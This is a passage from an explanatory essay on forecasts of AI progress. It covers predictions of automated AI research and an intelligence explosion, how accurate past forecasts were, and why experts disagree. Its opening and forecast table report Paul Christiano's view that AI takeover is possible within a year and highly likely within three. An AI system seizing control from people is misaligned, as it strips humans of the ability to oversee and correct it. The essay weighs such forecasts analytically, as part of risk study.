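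Paul Christiano, who helped develop AI training from human feedback, has the most alarming forecast. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano called the risk of a takeover within three years high in his Hinton Lectures that month, a stronger claim about a longer period.

In April 2026, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30% (*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*).

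| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | A sudden intelligence explosion | No sign of one |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research | Median of 2031 |
| Hinton, Bengio and 20 others | AI doing months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028, tentatively |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
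| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, perhaps in 2027 |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Possible within a year, high risk within three |

Sorting the forecasts by event makes some disagreements larger and others smaller. Patel's 2030 and Greenblatt's 2031 look close, but the event Patel forecasts for 2030 should come after the one Greenblatt forecasts for 2031. Naam and Christiano, on the other hand, could both be right, since AI systems might take over without a sudden explosion.

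### Scoring the record

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others "superforecasters" with excellent records on general questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

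People who follow AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, mostly readers of an AI newsletter and its social media posts, who made forecasts for the end of 2025:

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | almost none |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% | almost none |
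| Real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% | too fast |
| Simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% | too slow |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 62% | 82% | too slow |
| Yearly revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | too slow |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 2% | 0.6% | too fast |

The next year was harder to forecast. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on the same mathematics test by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was more optimistic than most forecasts. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Ajeya Cotra made predictions for 2026 on 14 January, and by February she thought those about software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

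Forecasts have also predicted progress too soon. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent predictions by September and marked four as misses, including that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so their 20% success rate is weak evidence about careful forecasters. Some of the misses were errors of timing, since AI's share of merged code at Anthropic passed 80% in May 2026. Todd suggests as a rule of thumb that what AI company leaders expect in six months tends to arrive in six to 18 months.

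Greenblatt has erred in both directions. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps reaching a time horizon of eight hours by August. That didn't happen, and in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he judged progress that year to be only somewhat faster than before.

In April 2026, Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of only 1.15 or 1.2. This is lower than its estimate that AI made engineers at the leading companies about 1.6 times as fast, because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only part of progress. Expectations for the year were not much higher, at 1.15 to 1.3. METR's later figures imply a factor of 1.7.

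His April estimate may still have been right. If AI added 0.15 to 0.2 to the pace in April and 0.7 by the end of October, its contribution doubled about twice in seven months, close to the doubling times that Lifland and colleagues were already discussing for coding. The error would then have been to expect slow growth. There may also have been little error. At the low end of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3, AI's part would be about 1.24, which is within the range people expected.

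### Disagreement about facts and about models

Some of these disputes are about poorly measured facts and would end if everyone had the same data. Two examples are how much faster AI makes Anthropic's researchers and whether progress has sped up outside programming and mathematics. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields, where a computer can check the answers.

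Other disputes would continue. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes some observers who see researchers' use of AI as the start of Good's feedback loop, and others who see it as something like the move from paper to spreadsheets. Both groups agree about what the researchers are doing, but they disagree about what happens next because their forecasts depend on how they model the loop.

New data can narrow disagreements between forecasters when they disagree about facts. In August, the medians of the three AI Futures forecasters were more than two years apart. In November, after METR's assessment, all three thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. Much of their disagreement was apparently about a fact, the size of the current speed-up. Accurate short-term forecasts don't settle disputes about forecasters' models. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level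 machines by 2030 predicted 2025 about as accurately as those who expected them later. Two people can agree on next year's test scores and still disagree about whether the tests measure anything that leads to automated research.

Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A forecaster who knew which expert to trust would therefore still have a wide range of dates.

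Wide disagreement shows that people know too little to forecast well, but it is not evidence that an explosion is coming unless experts would disagree more in a world heading for one than in a world that isn't. Suppose someone thinks an explosion has a 30% chance. If experts would be this divided 90% of the time in either world, the chance stays at 30%. If they would be this divided 90% of the time before an explosion and 60% of the time otherwise, it rises to 39%. One reason to expect disagreement in both worlds is that when the loop gain is close to 1, tiny differences in the inputs produce very different forecast dates, whether the true value is above or below 1.

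### Selection and shared sources

Agreement among experts can mislead too. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25; the rest declined or never replied. They found ten of the 25 through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. They asked for people who might disagree, which helps, but their sample can't show what share of AI researchers hold any given view, and they don't claim that it does.

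Many forecasts also rely on the same few sources. The 22 researchers, Patel and the AI Futures group all cite Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. Patel and the AI Futures group also rely on METR's assessment, which was the biggest single reason the AI Futures group changed its forecast. METR acknowledges that readers can't check most of the key evidence behind that assessment.

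Averaging forecasts doesn't remove an error they share. Suppose each of 25 forecasters is off by about a year because of a shared cause, and by another year for reasons of their own. Averaging reduces the individual error to about 0.2 years (1 divided by the square root of 25), but the average is still off by about a year because of the shared error. The forecasters would look more reliable than they are, because their dates would cluster around the wrong one.

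Nobody has a record of forecasting intelligence explosions. Someone who predicts test scores well has shown that they can extend a trend, but an explosion is by definition a departure from the old trend. Many of the boldest forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If companies or governments do slow it and 2027 passes without a Superhuman AI Researcher, people could still disagree about whether the forecasts were wrong.
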